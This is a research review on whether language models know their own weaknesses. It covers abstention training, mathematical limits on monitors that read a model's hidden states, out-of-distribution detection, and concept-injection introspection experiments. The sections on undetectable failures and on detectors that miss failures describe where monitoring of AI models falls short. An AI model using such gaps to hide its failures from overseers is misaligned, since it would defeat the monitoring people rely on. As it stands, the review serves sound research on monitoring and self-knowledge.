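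*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tests whether models make better decisions when they have information about their own weaknesses. The benchmark has 5,000 questions in eight subjects and 597 tasks in which a model can act on its own, use a tool or hand over the work. It covers 16 models and about 250,000 evaluation instances, counting the same question again for each model, response format and condition.

Each task had two parts that required different skills. Wang classed a subject as weak for a model if the model's accuracy in it was below its own median, and measured how often the model went ahead with a weak part and got it wrong.

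| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about past performance | 0.600 |
| The model sees its own scores by subject | 0.605 |
| The model sees its scores and instructions on how to use them | 0.514 |
| A separate program uses the scores to decide what to hand over | 0.143 |

Showing models their scores made no measurable difference, but adding instructions helped a little. Wang concludes that models mainly have trouble acting on self-knowledge, and that external controls are more promising than improving their self-knowledge.

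The last row overstates the benefit of external control, because a part the model never attempts can't count as its failure. About 39% of the handovers were unnecessary. When the fallback was right only half the time, overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%, a useful gain but much smaller than the fall in confident failures.

The results also don't show that models ignore an internal signal, because Wang supplied the scores in the prompt and had no access to hidden states. The benchmark's main measure of self-knowledge compares a model's accuracy when it bets with its accuracy when it doesn't. The measure doesn't account for the size of the bet, so it can't show whether the model bet less when it was wrong. A separate experiment suggests that the models' self-knowledge was poor. On tasks that combined two subjects, every model's average confidence was above 73%, while its accuracy was below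 54%. Most of the 16 models tested were open, and the exceptions included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now well behind the leading systems.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can try to train a model to use its internal signal of missing knowledge. In a common method, they ask the model many questions, keep its correct answers as targets, and replace the incorrect ones with "I don't know". Training then strengthens whatever features predict whether a question's target is an answer or "I don't know". The internal signal is one such feature, but the type of question may be another.

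Suppose a model answers 100 questions about chemists' birth dates and 100 about their nationalities, and gets 20 of the dates and 80 of the nationalities right. If training teaches it to decline every question about a birth date, it will decline 80 of the 100 questions it got wrong and only 20 of the 100 it got right. Its abstention will look much better, even though it uses no information about any particular chemist.

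An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, used a probe to choose the training examples. They trained the probe on 10,000 trivia questions to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They then applied it to other questions and kept the 25% on which its prediction was most decisive. Of these, they trained the model to answer the ones it was likely to get right and decline the others. The filtering was meant to remove misleading labels, such as those produced by lucky guesses.

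The main score runs from 0 to 100 and combines performance on questions the original model got right with abstention on those it got wrong. The table compares the paper's method with ordinary training on correct and incorrect answers, and with training on all of the probe's predictions.

| Model and questions | Ordinary labels | All probe labels | Most decisive probe labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 74.4 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
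| Llama 3 8B, search queries | 58.7 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, SimpleQA | 25.4 | 22.6 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 75.0 | 73.3 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, SimpleQA | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The method helps in every row, but some gains are small. The comparison can't show that the model learned to use its own internal signal, because the probe may pass on public cues. In *No Answer Needed*, such cues were enough to predict success on trivia. If a text-only predictor chose training examples that worked just as well, the gains in the table would not require any internal signal.

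Park and colleagues used more direct controls. Their method, called ESMA, makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores each copy, and moves the original's weights towards those of the better copies. Each copy answers a factual question and, in a separate conversation, says whether it knows the answer. It earns one point if its answer is right and one point if the two responses agree, meaning a right answer with a "yes" or a wrong answer with a "no". If only agreement earned points, a copy could succeed by giving wrong answers on purpose and always saying "no".

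They measured the result with a version of d′ that compares how often the model says "yes" when it is right and when it is wrong. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this score rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while accuracy stayed almost the same. The 3B model reached 1.02, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.95 and GPT-5.2 at 0.94, but the 3B model's accuracy on the factual questions also rose, from 36% to 51%.

The improvement carried over to a single prompt that was not used in training and let the model say "I don't know". The share of replies that matched whether the model was right rose from 52% to 65% for the 1.5B model, from 60% to 78% for the 3B and from 60% to 67% for the 7B. This makes it unlikely that the models had merely adapted to one prompt. But both tests used TriviaQA, so a rule about types of trivia could also explain the result. Park and colleagues also report improvements on other question sets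 and in other languages, which would require a more general rule.

Their strongest control used invented facts. They first taught the 1.5B model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then applied ESMA using ordinary trivia. The type of question should be little help in telling which fictional facts the model had learned, and general familiarity from earlier training could not help. On the fictional questions, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

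The other published figures make this result much less convincing. After ESMA, the model got 51.09% of the fictional questions right, so always saying "no" would have matched its performance 48.91% of the time. Its actual replies matched 48.97% of the time. If it said "yes" more often when it was right, as the positive d′ implies, it must have said "no" to nearly every question, and the increase in d′ depends on very few "yes" replies. The training may have improved the ranking of the fictional questions, but the model almost never used that ranking in its replies.

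Steering could provide a more direct test. Before training, a researcher could find a direction that predicts failure and measure how much a push along it changes refusals on questions of one type. If training strengthens the link between this signal and behaviour, the same push should change refusals more after training, while pushes along random directions should have no more effect than before. If the model learns only to decline certain types of question, its refusals could improve without becoming more responsive to the signal.

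## Failures that cannot be detected from the representation

A model can learn to use a warning only if its representation contains one, and some failures produce no warning. Suppose a biographical dictionary misprints a chemist's birthplace as Uppsala instead of Lund, and a model learns the wrong town. It stores and recalls "Uppsala" the same way it would have stored and recalled "Lund". Nothing in its hidden state marks the error, so a monitor (any procedure that reads the hidden state and produces a warning score) cannot detect it.

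### An upper limit on any monitor

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

The result is in bits and is 0 if X and Y are independent. If half of a model's answers are failures, the uncertainty about F is 1 bit, so the representation Z can supply at most 1 bit of information about F.

Let M be the output of a monitor that reads only Z. The monitor can be a simple probe or a huge network, and it can use random numbers, as long as nothing except Z tells it about the case in hand. Someone who already knows Z then learns nothing more about F from M, or in symbols, I(F; M | Z) = 0. The chain rule for mutual information splits what Z and M jointly reveal about F in two ways:

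I(F; Z, M) = I(F; Z) + I(F; M | Z) = I(F; Z),

I(F; Z, M) = I(F; M) + I(F; Z | M).

The last term can't be negative, so

I(F; M) ≤ I(F; Z).

This limit is the data-processing inequality. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) proves a sharper version for noisy steps, each of which multiplies the information by a factor of at most 1. Training the monitor on labelled failures doesn't loosen the limit, because training sets its weights before the new case arrives. If I(F; Z) = 0, the warning scores have the same distribution for failures and successes, so the AUROC is 0.5.

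More often, a representation encodes some failures and not others. Suppose a model has 100 successes and 100 failures, and call each value of Z a code. Forty of the failures produce codes that no success produces. The other 60 are spread over the successes' codes in the same proportions as the successes themselves. There are 10,000 pairs of a success and a failure. A perfect monitor ranks all 4,000 pairs that involve the first 40 failures correctly. In the other 6,000, the two scores come from the same distribution, so the monitor gets half right on average. The best possible AUROC is therefore

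0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

In this example, Z supplies about 0.24 of the 1 bit needed to identify every failure. The monitor can flag the first 40 failures with no false alarms. To catch half of the other 60, it would also have to flag about half of the successes, even with more labels or a larger probe.

### Different questions with the same score

Language models almost never give different prompts exactly the same code. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a standard model with random initial weights gives different prompts different hidden states at the last token with probability 1, and that ordinary training preserves this. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states of one layer.

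A hidden state can therefore identify the question without indicating whether the answer is right. A monitor could recover the chemist's name from the state but not the chemist's true birthplace. With a list of true birthplaces, it could check the answer, but the warning would then come partly from the list. Whether the limit applies also depends on what the researcher treats as random. If the set of questions is fixed and the model always gives the same answers, the code determines the question and therefore whether the model fails, so I(F; Z) is as high as it can be. If misprints instead occur at random and always substitute an equally plausible town, I(F; Z) is zero. A monitor used on questions about new chemists is closer to the second situation.

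Limited memory can also give true and false claims the same score. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model that has to memorize random facts, such as phone numbers, from a much larger set of plausible claims. It gives each claim a confidence score, and a standard training loss measures its errors. They prove that the best possible model gives every fact the same high score, gives a fraction q of the false claims exactly that score too, and gives the rest 0. The fraction depends only on memory:

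bits stored per fact = log₂(1/q).

With 4 bits per fact, one in 16 false claims gets the same score as the facts, so no threshold can reject those claims without rejecting every fact. A model can accept fewer false claims if it also rejects some true ones. By a bound in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), a model with 4 bits per fact that accepts only half of the facts must still accept about one in 1,000 false claims.

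Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters, and some false strings got scores as high as the true ones. In 12 fine-tuning runs of a Qwen model on invented ID numbers or real book numbers, the scores reflected 14% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. The theory covers only facts without a pattern, so it applies better to phone numbers than to birthplaces, which a model can partly guess from names.

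### Domain feature collapse

Training can also discard information that a monitor would need. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and from out-of-distribution detection, the task of flagging inputs unlike those in the training data. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) draws a parallel between this task and detecting false statements made by language models.

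Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, studied classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as slides of colon tissue. They assume that each image x consists of two independent parts: domain features x_d, which show that it is a tissue slide, and class features x_y, which determine its label y. They also assume that the representation z keeps everything in x that helps to predict y, and that training minimizes

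I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where β sets how much predicting the label matters compared with keeping z simple. Their theorem is that I(x_d; z) = 0, so the representation retains nothing about the domain. Every z that keeps all the label information has the same second term, so only the first term can distinguish them. Storing anything about the domain would raise the first term without helping to predict the label.

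The paper acknowledges that ordinary training only approximates this. It uses another result, Fano's inequality, to cover cases where a little domain information survives. For example, if images come equally from two domains and the representation retains 0.1 bits of information about the domain, any method of predicting the domain from the representation will be wrong at least 32% of the time. The theorem also covers only the distribution of training images, so it doesn't determine what code the network will give an image from outside that distribution.

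The experiments used 11 datasets, including satellite photographs, playing cards, leaf diseases and yoga poses. In each, the researchers held out a third of the classes to provide unfamiliar images from the same domain. Unfamiliar images from other domains included handwritten digits, house numbers and chest X-rays. The table shows how many unfamiliar images each detector accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. The figures are for a fine-tuned ResNet-50, averaged over ten datasets and excluding the rock photographs discussed below. The last two rows also use DINOv2, a network that other researchers had trained on a wide variety of images.

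| Detector | Unseen classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Distance from the training classes (Mahalanobis) | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Distance to nearest training images, in DINOv2 | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then distance in the fine-tuned network | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The fine-tuned network's detectors accepted many images that anyone could see did not belong. For colon tissue, the highest class probability accepted 38.2% of handwritten digits. (The abstract gives 53%, which is the average over eight outside datasets.)

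However, the collapse was far from complete. Averaged over the ten datasets, the highest class probability separated familiar images from those of other domains with an AUROC of 0.87, and the Mahalanobis distance did so with 0.94. Both would have been 0.5 if the representation had contained no trace of the difference. A detector can also fail when the representation does contain the information. With colon tissue as the familiar domain, a method called ReAct accepted 41.0% of chest X-rays as familiar, while the highest class probability from the same network accepted only 3.3%. Yang and colleagues say that they did not measure I(x_d; z) directly, and that poor detection could reflect inefficient use of domain information.

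Their remedy is the filter in the last row. It measures the distance from a new image to its 50th-nearest training image in DINOv2's representation, and rejects the image if that distance is greater than it is for 99% of the training images. An ordinary detector on the fine-tuned network then checks the remaining images. The filter rejects about 1% of legitimate images and does not help detect unseen classes from the same domain. On the rock photographs, outliers such as a picture of a marble countertop pushed the threshold too high, and the filter let through 52.5% of images from other domains, or 27.9% with a stricter threshold.

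### An airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier

A detector can also miss new inputs because it measures something other than newness. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that is trained only on cats and dogs and then given an image of an airplane. If pointed shapes count as evidence for "cat", the wings and tail could make the airplane look like a clear example of a cat. The image's features would then be close to those of the training cats, and the classifier's confidence would be high.

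Feature-based detectors measure whether an input's features are atypical, and confidence-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label applies. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source. A new object can have typical features, and a familiar photograph can be hard to label because it contains two objects.

To test the first kind, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. On networks trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, they also fitted an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even the oracle made errors, with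 a rate above 5% on a difficult set with the largest network. A more flexible classifier might find information that the oracle missed, so the error they call irreducible is irreducible only for linear classifiers and is not the limit set by I(F; Z).

Confidence-based detectors also did badly. Across 14 networks, they accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. When the familiar images had several valid labels, the AUROC fell to about 0.6.

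This criticism is less serious for someone who wants to detect failures instead of new inputs. In one text test, a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of examples from a different dataset, SNLI. But SNLI requires the same kind of judgment, so the model may have answered many of these correctly, in which case it was right to accept them. Low confidence in a familiar but ambiguous photograph may also be a useful warning that the label is wrong. The airplane is a problem under either definition, because neither "cat" nor "dog" can be right.

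### Decodable and detectable failures

The oracle has labelled examples of the inputs it has to catch, which a deployed detector usually lacks. A failure is *decodable* if a probe trained on labelled failures can find it, and *detectable* if a system can find it without labelled failures. Nearly all the probe results earlier in this report measure decodability.

The gap can be large even when the representation contains plenty of information. Suppose Z has 77 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and failures differ from successes only by an average shift of 2 in one of them. A probe trained with labelled failures can learn to use only that number and reach an AUROC of about 0.92. A detector trained only on successes has no information about which number shifts. If it measures the total distance from the average success, random variation in the other 76 numbers hides most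 of the shift, and its AUROC is only about 0.59.

In the benchmark study *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (July 2026) measured this gap with a detector that uses 77 numbers to describe how a network's representation changes when the researcher switches off parts of its attention mechanism. The detector learns the usual pattern from familiar inputs and flags departures from it.

On a set of scanned documents, with memos as the unfamiliar class, the detector's AUROC was 0.326, well below chance. A linear probe trained with labels on the same 77 numbers scored 1.000. The detector scored low because of contamination. The network had trained on memos, and the examples used to teach the detector what was familiar also included them. The detector was therefore right to treat memos as familiar, but this counted as an error on the benchmark. When Balachandran removed memos from the training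 data, retrained the network and refitted the detector, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The labelled probe's score fell slightly, to 0.985, because the retrained network had not learned to recognize memos as a class.

A smaller gap remained after the correction. Across 19 uncontaminated comparisons, the labelled probe's AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 1.00. The table compares the probe with the best of three detectors that had no labelled unfamiliar examples.

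| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | With labels | Best without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | House numbers | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Other documents | Memos | 0.985 | 0.937 |
| Other documents | Résumés | 0.992 | 0.888 |
| Other newsgroup posts | Posts about Mac hardware | 0.882 | 0.595 |

Balachandran concludes that no detector without labels closes the gap with the labelled probe, but the published results include one exception, where such a detector scored 0.940 and the probe 0.918. This can happen because two of the three detectors read the network's full representation, while the probe read only the 77 numbers derived from it. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of labels with the effect of reading a different representation. An earlier version of the study reported that the gap grows as unfamiliar inputs become more similar to familiar ones. Balachandran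 retracted this after finding that the measure of similarity was a detector's score. With an independent measure, the correlation weakened from −0.79 to −0.035.

Theory gives a reason to expect labels to matter. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) models a detector that sees an endless series of true statements and must decide whether a language model ever produces a false one. The paper proves that, for most collections of possible truths, no detector can be sure to settle on the right verdict. If the series also includes false statements labelled as false, there is always a detector that eventually settles on the right verdict. The result sets no limit on how long this takes. The verdict is also about the model as a whole, so the result doesn't show that a detector could identify each false answer.

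### Adding evidence from outside the representation

A monitor can exceed the limit set by Z if it has some further evidence E about the case. The same derivation then gives

I(F; M) ≤ I(F; Z, E) = I(F; Z) + I(F; E | Z).

The possible gain is whatever E reveals about failures that Z does not. A failure that leaves no trace in either remains undetectable.

Earlier layers may retain details that later ones discard, such as the visual style that distinguishes a tissue slide from an X-ray. Each layer computes its hidden states from those of the layer before, so the earlier layer as a whole contains at least as much information about the input. That information can still be harder to extract, as it was for the probes in *No Answer Needed*, presumably because the network has not yet done the computation that makes likely success easy to detect. Even the first layer is computed only from the input,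 and the question about the misprinted chemist contains no sign of the misprint, so no layer does either.

**Other models** help when their training preserved something the first model's training discarded. In the example with 100 failures, suppose a second model gives distinctive codes to 30 of the 60 hidden failures and doesn't separate the other 30 from the successes. The best AUROC then rises from 0.7 to 0.85 (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5). DINOv2 helped in this way with images from other domains, but not with unseen classes from the same domain.

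Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, proved a counterpart to domain feature collapse. Under similar assumptions, a network trained without labels retains nothing about any label that is independent of its training task. When they held out some facial expressions as unfamiliar, a detector based on such a network had an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.71 for an ordinary classifier. A detector based on a model trained on captioned images reached 0.81 on unseen types of car, which captions often name, but only 0.44 on facial expressions. They also cite an earlier theorem that if one representation retains less about the input than another, some label exists that only the fuller one can help predict. A second model could have the same gap as the first. For example, two language models trained on the same dictionary could both learn the same misprint.

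**Tools** such as a search engine can supply facts that no model has stored. Guo and Li note that retrieval removes the memory limit in their theory, because the model no longer has to hold every fact. But the source may omit the chemist or contain the same misprint. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) examines what one can certify with external evidence, and relates this to the difference between faithfulness to a source and correctness. A system also has to decide when to search. If it searches only when its internal signal is low, it will look up the 40 failures with distinctive codes and treat the other 60 like successes. Always searching avoids this problem but takes more time and money.

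Feedback from the world, such as a user's correction, can reveal a failure that no internal signal marked, but only after the system has answered. It also provides labels, which can make future failures detectable if they can be decoded from the representation. How well those labels generalize depends on how similar later failures are to the labelled ones. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then correctly rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.

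Feedback can teach the monitor only how common the 60 hidden failures are. They share their codes with 100 successes, so the monitor could learn to report 62.5% confidence whenever one of those codes appears. That confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but the best AUROC would still be 0.7. The system can store a correction and answer properly if the same question comes up again, but this doesn't help it with a different chemist whose birthplace was also misprinted.

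## Whether a reliable signal amounts to self-representation

A model may decline questions because of a private signal that tracks missing knowledge and still have no state that represents its information as poor. Singh and colleagues argue that no accuracy score could show that a model has such a state.

They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must draw on private information, which they call privileged access, and it must come from a second-order representation, with content such as "my answer was a guess".

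A system can have privileged access without second-order representation because a language model does all its work on hidden states. When a model judges whether a film review is positive, it relies on its hidden states, but nobody concludes that it introspects on them. A report about the model itself can use hidden states in the same way, as when a threshold rule prints "my activations were altered". If normal hidden states have a size of about 10 and altered ones about 14, a threshold of 12 will make the printed sentence right nearly every time. A system that represented its own processing and judged it abnormal would print the same sentence on the same trials, with the same accuracy.

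Singh and colleagues compare the difference to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain and act on descriptions of those values.

The gap between the two conditions also affects what they consider the best-controlled positive result on self-report. Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to choose between products, such as condos, for 100 imaginary people. Each person's preferences came from five randomly drawn weights, which never appeared in the training data and which nobody could have guessed from the questions. The weights the models reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. But the models may have stored a fact about each set of preferences during training and retrieved it like any other fact, without monitoring how they made a choice.

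### Injecting a concept into Claude

The most discussed evidence for introspection in language models comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic first published in October 2025. Lindsey defines introspection functionally. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, must change if the state changes, and must not be something the model could infer from its own earlier output. He also requires that the description derive from an internal representation of the state, but acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence of this.

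For each of 50 words, he recorded a model's activations on a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for the concept. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he added the concept vector to the activations from just before the question through the end of the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection and then named the concept.

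Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In one failed trial, with the vector for "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

Naming the concept is the less impressive part, since adding a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to talk about bread. Saying "yes, I detect an injected thought" before mentioning bread takes an additional step, and this is Lindsey's indirect evidence for a representation of the state itself. He checked several other explanations:

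- Injection might push the model towards "yes" in general. It did not raise the rate of "yes" on unrelated questions whose answer was plainly no.
- The model might claim to detect a thought as a pretext for talking about the concept. When the prompt invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.
- Any large disturbance might produce the report. Random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection on only nine of 100 trials.

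The last control is weaker than it looks. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that, in such experiments, matching vectors by size does not ensure that they do equal damage to the model's processing. A concept vector might disrupt the network in ways that a random vector of the same size does not.

Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) suggests that the model may have an anomaly detector, which flags activity that is unusual for the context. Such a detector might have developed to catch inconsistencies in ordinary text. It would resemble the threshold rule, but with a better measure of abnormality.

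### When only the prompt changes

In Lindsey's experiment, the statements "my activations were altered" and "something about my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding a condition in which only the prompt pushes the model towards a concept. The prompt opens by telling the model that it is obsessed with, say, sushi, and must relate everything it says to it. This "gaslight" condition may put the model in an unusual state, but the researchers add nothing to its activations.

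They tested five open models. Qwen 2.5 72B almost never reported an injection, so its results are not very informative. When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", the other four (two Llama 3.1 models, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B) often reported an injection in the gaslight condition. The table gives the share of trials on which two of them did so.

| Model | No intervention | Concept injected | Concept only in the prompt |
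|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |

In the first two columns, Gemma has no false alarms and some correct detections, though fewer than Claude. But it reported an injection more than four times as often when the concept was only in the prompt as when the concept was injected.

The researchers then told the models about all three conditions and offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. On injected trials, Llama 3.1 8B chose "injection" 28.9% of the time and "prompt manipulation" 30.0%.

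With a differently worded prompt, Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better than this summary suggests. When it reported either kind of interference, it chose "injection" 52% of the time on injected trials and 38% of the time on gaslight trials. The results varied widely between concepts, so the difference may mean little. The model's best results came from injecting at layer 2 of 80, where adding a concept is probably much closer to changing the words of the prompt than it was in Lindsey's experiment. That could have made the two conditions unusually hard to tell apart.

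Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports are no evidence of access to hidden states, which leaves open whether the models have such access. A system could represent its own state correctly without knowing where the state came from, much as a person can notice a tune in her head without knowing what put it there. Conversely, a model that passed the three-way test might only have learned to recognize a pattern that injections leave. The test therefore checks whether a report is specifically about injection, which is a weaker condition than second-order representation.

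### Detection without identification

A model may detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). At the best layer, Qwen detected injections in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. The share that identified the right concept never exceeded 13.9% for Qwen or 12.9% for Llama.

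Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and about 75% of those guesses were "apple". If the models had partial access to the content, one would expect near misses, such as "flute" for an injected "trumpet". Instead, both models defaulted to common, concrete and pleasant words.

Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began to reply. Its detection rate hardly changed, but when the injection was at later layers, it named the right concept much less often. When the injection continued into the reply, correct names tended to come later than wrong ones. At layer 35, correct names appeared after about 43 words on average, and wrong ones after about 12. They infer that the model detects an anomaly early, but names the right concept only if continued steering eventually pushes the word into its reply.

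Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show how much of the apparent detection can be a bias toward answering "yes". At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say after an injection that *another* model had received one as to say that it had received one itself. Even at layer 30, where Qwen said "yes" clearly more often about itself, a strong injection led it to claim in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported detecting an injection more often than it made either of these claims, so they conclude that bias does not explain all of the detection.

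Some evidence suggests, to the contrary, that a model can identify the content of an injected concept. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters could identify which of nine concepts had been injected into its earlier context. The model's answers carried 0.61 bits of information about the injected concept, rising to 1.05 bits after the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes its name more probable whether or not the model recognizes anything, and that the experiment doesn't clearly separate this effect from recognition.

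Failure to identify the concept doesn't rule out a second-order representation. A state with the content "something about my processing is unusual" would be second-order even without further detail, and Lindsey's definition allows for this. Lederman and Mahowald liken their result to an influential account of human introspection, in which people register that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was. But the threshold rule would also detect injections without identifying them.

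### Carruthers, Proust and Shea on the animal evidence

Philosophers had already reached a similar impasse over animals that avoid difficult trials, such as the dolphin with its third paddle. Peter Carruthers holds that such responses need only first-order states. *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019) describes this as an opposing view. On Carruthers's account, uncertainty and curiosity are feelings directed at the world, much like fear, and they prompt action without giving the animal any information about its own perception or memory. For example, a starving bee can be curious about where the nectar is without representing that it doesn't know.

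This view easily explains why a model might decline a question. Suppose the model's best guess is that a chemist was born in Lund, its confidence signal is 0.4, and a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. The threshold for answering is 0.5, so the model declines. The 0.4 can be the probability that the chemist was born in Lund. The signal is then about a person and a town, and neither it nor the rule for declining refers to the model or its knowledge.

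Proust agrees that an uncertain animal need not represent its mental states as mental states, but she argues that it can still monitor and control its own cognitive activity, using cues such as how quickly an answer comes or how many alternatives compete with it. She calls this procedural metacognition. In one study she cites, 3-year-olds could skip questions they would probably have got wrong, but this ability did not correlate with how well they did on tests of understanding false beliefs. The children could apparently act on uncertainty whether or not they could reason well about minds.

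She also cites an experiment by Kepecs and colleagues in which rats judged which of two odours was stronger in a mixture, then waited for a reward. The rats could give up and start a new trial, so their willingness to wait indicated their confidence. This willingness differed between right and wrong choices about the same mixture, which can't be explained by the rats learning how often each mixture led to a reward. The result is good evidence against the simplest reward-based account, but weaker evidence against explanations based on first-order states in general, because the smell may have seemed less clear to the rat on the trials it got wrong.

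Carruthers objects that if internal prediction and correction were enough for metacognition, many ordinary systems would qualify, including the one that controls movement. The entry on metacognition in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives keeping one's balance as an example. Proust replies that metacognition applies to activities whose goal is information, such as remembering, and that it works through conscious feelings an agent can act on or disregard.

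Only part of this reply applies to a language model. When a model declines a question about a chemist, it controls an attempt to recall something, and its signal could come from the retrieval process, for instance from competition between several towns as possible answers. In that respect the model could meet Proust's functional definition. But no test establishes that a language model has conscious feelings, so on her account it is unclear what distinguishes the model's signal from an automatic correction.

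Shea doesn't require consciousness, although he regards conscious cases as the clearest. He proposes that a non-conceptual state can be about another representation because of its role in controlling thought, even if the thinker lacks the concept of knowledge. Uncertainty leads people to move to get a better view, ask someone or think longer, while certainty leads them to stop and decide. A state that plays this role seems to be about certainty or uncertainty, and the role may be part of what gives it that content.

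He warns that there is often a rival explanation. When people estimate an object's size from sight and touch, for example, they give more weight to the more precise sense. This looks like an assessment of the senses, but it could be a calculation that combines two sets of probabilities about the object.

If a model only declines to answer, the rival explanation is hard to rule out, since the 0.4 probability of Lund is enough to explain why it declines. Shea's reading gains support if the same signal also leads the model to search, draw another sample or reason for longer. A sharper test would use two chemists for whom the model gives Lund and Malmö a probability of 0.5 each. The model has learned that biographers of the first chemist have examined all the surviving records and still disagree, but it has learned almost nothing about the second. A search is likely to help only with the second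 chemist. If the model searches only in that case, it must be responding to something besides the probabilities of the two towns, such as how much it has learned about each chemist.

Carruthers could say that the model is merely curious about where the second chemist was born. Proust would ask him what triggers that curiosity. If it depends on the size of the gap in the available information, something has to assess that gap, which is close to what she means by monitoring.

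### Two models of confidence

Some disagreements of this kind become testable when researchers state the rival accounts as mathematical models. Singh and colleagues point to work by the psychologists Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw (2017) as an example of the designs needed. In a first-order model, the same internal evidence determines both the choice and the confidence in it. In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, confidence depends on knowledge of which choice was made and on separate evidence, which may be correlated with the evidence behind the choice.

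Suppose a model has to decide whether a chemist was born in Lund or Uppsala, and the two are equally likely beforehand. Its evidence x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 if the answer is Lund and −1 if it is Uppsala. It chooses Lund whenever x is above zero. In a first-order model, its confidence in Lund is then

P(Lund | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)).

If x is 0.5, confidence is 73%. As x approaches zero, confidence falls towards 50%, but it can't go lower, because the model would have chosen Uppsala if the evidence had favoured it.

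In the second-order model, x determines only the choice, and a second quantity y informs the confidence. Suppose y follows the same bell curves as x, with independent errors, and the system chooses Lund but y is −1.5. On its own, y gives odds for Lund of e^(−3), or about 0.05 to 1. The choice of Lund is also evidence, and because the choosing process is right 84% of the time, it multiplies the odds by 0.84/0.16, or 5.3. The result is about 0.26 to 1, so the system's confidence in Lund is 21%, which means it rates its own choice as probably wrong.

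The two models therefore make different predictions:

| | First-order model | Second-order model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in a choice between two equally likely options | Never below 50% | Can fall below 50% |
| Effect on confidence of learning which choice was made | None, because x already determines the choice | Can raise or lower it, here from 5% to 21% |
| Accuracy of confidence ratings | Limited by the evidence behind the choice | Can be better or worse than that evidence would allow |

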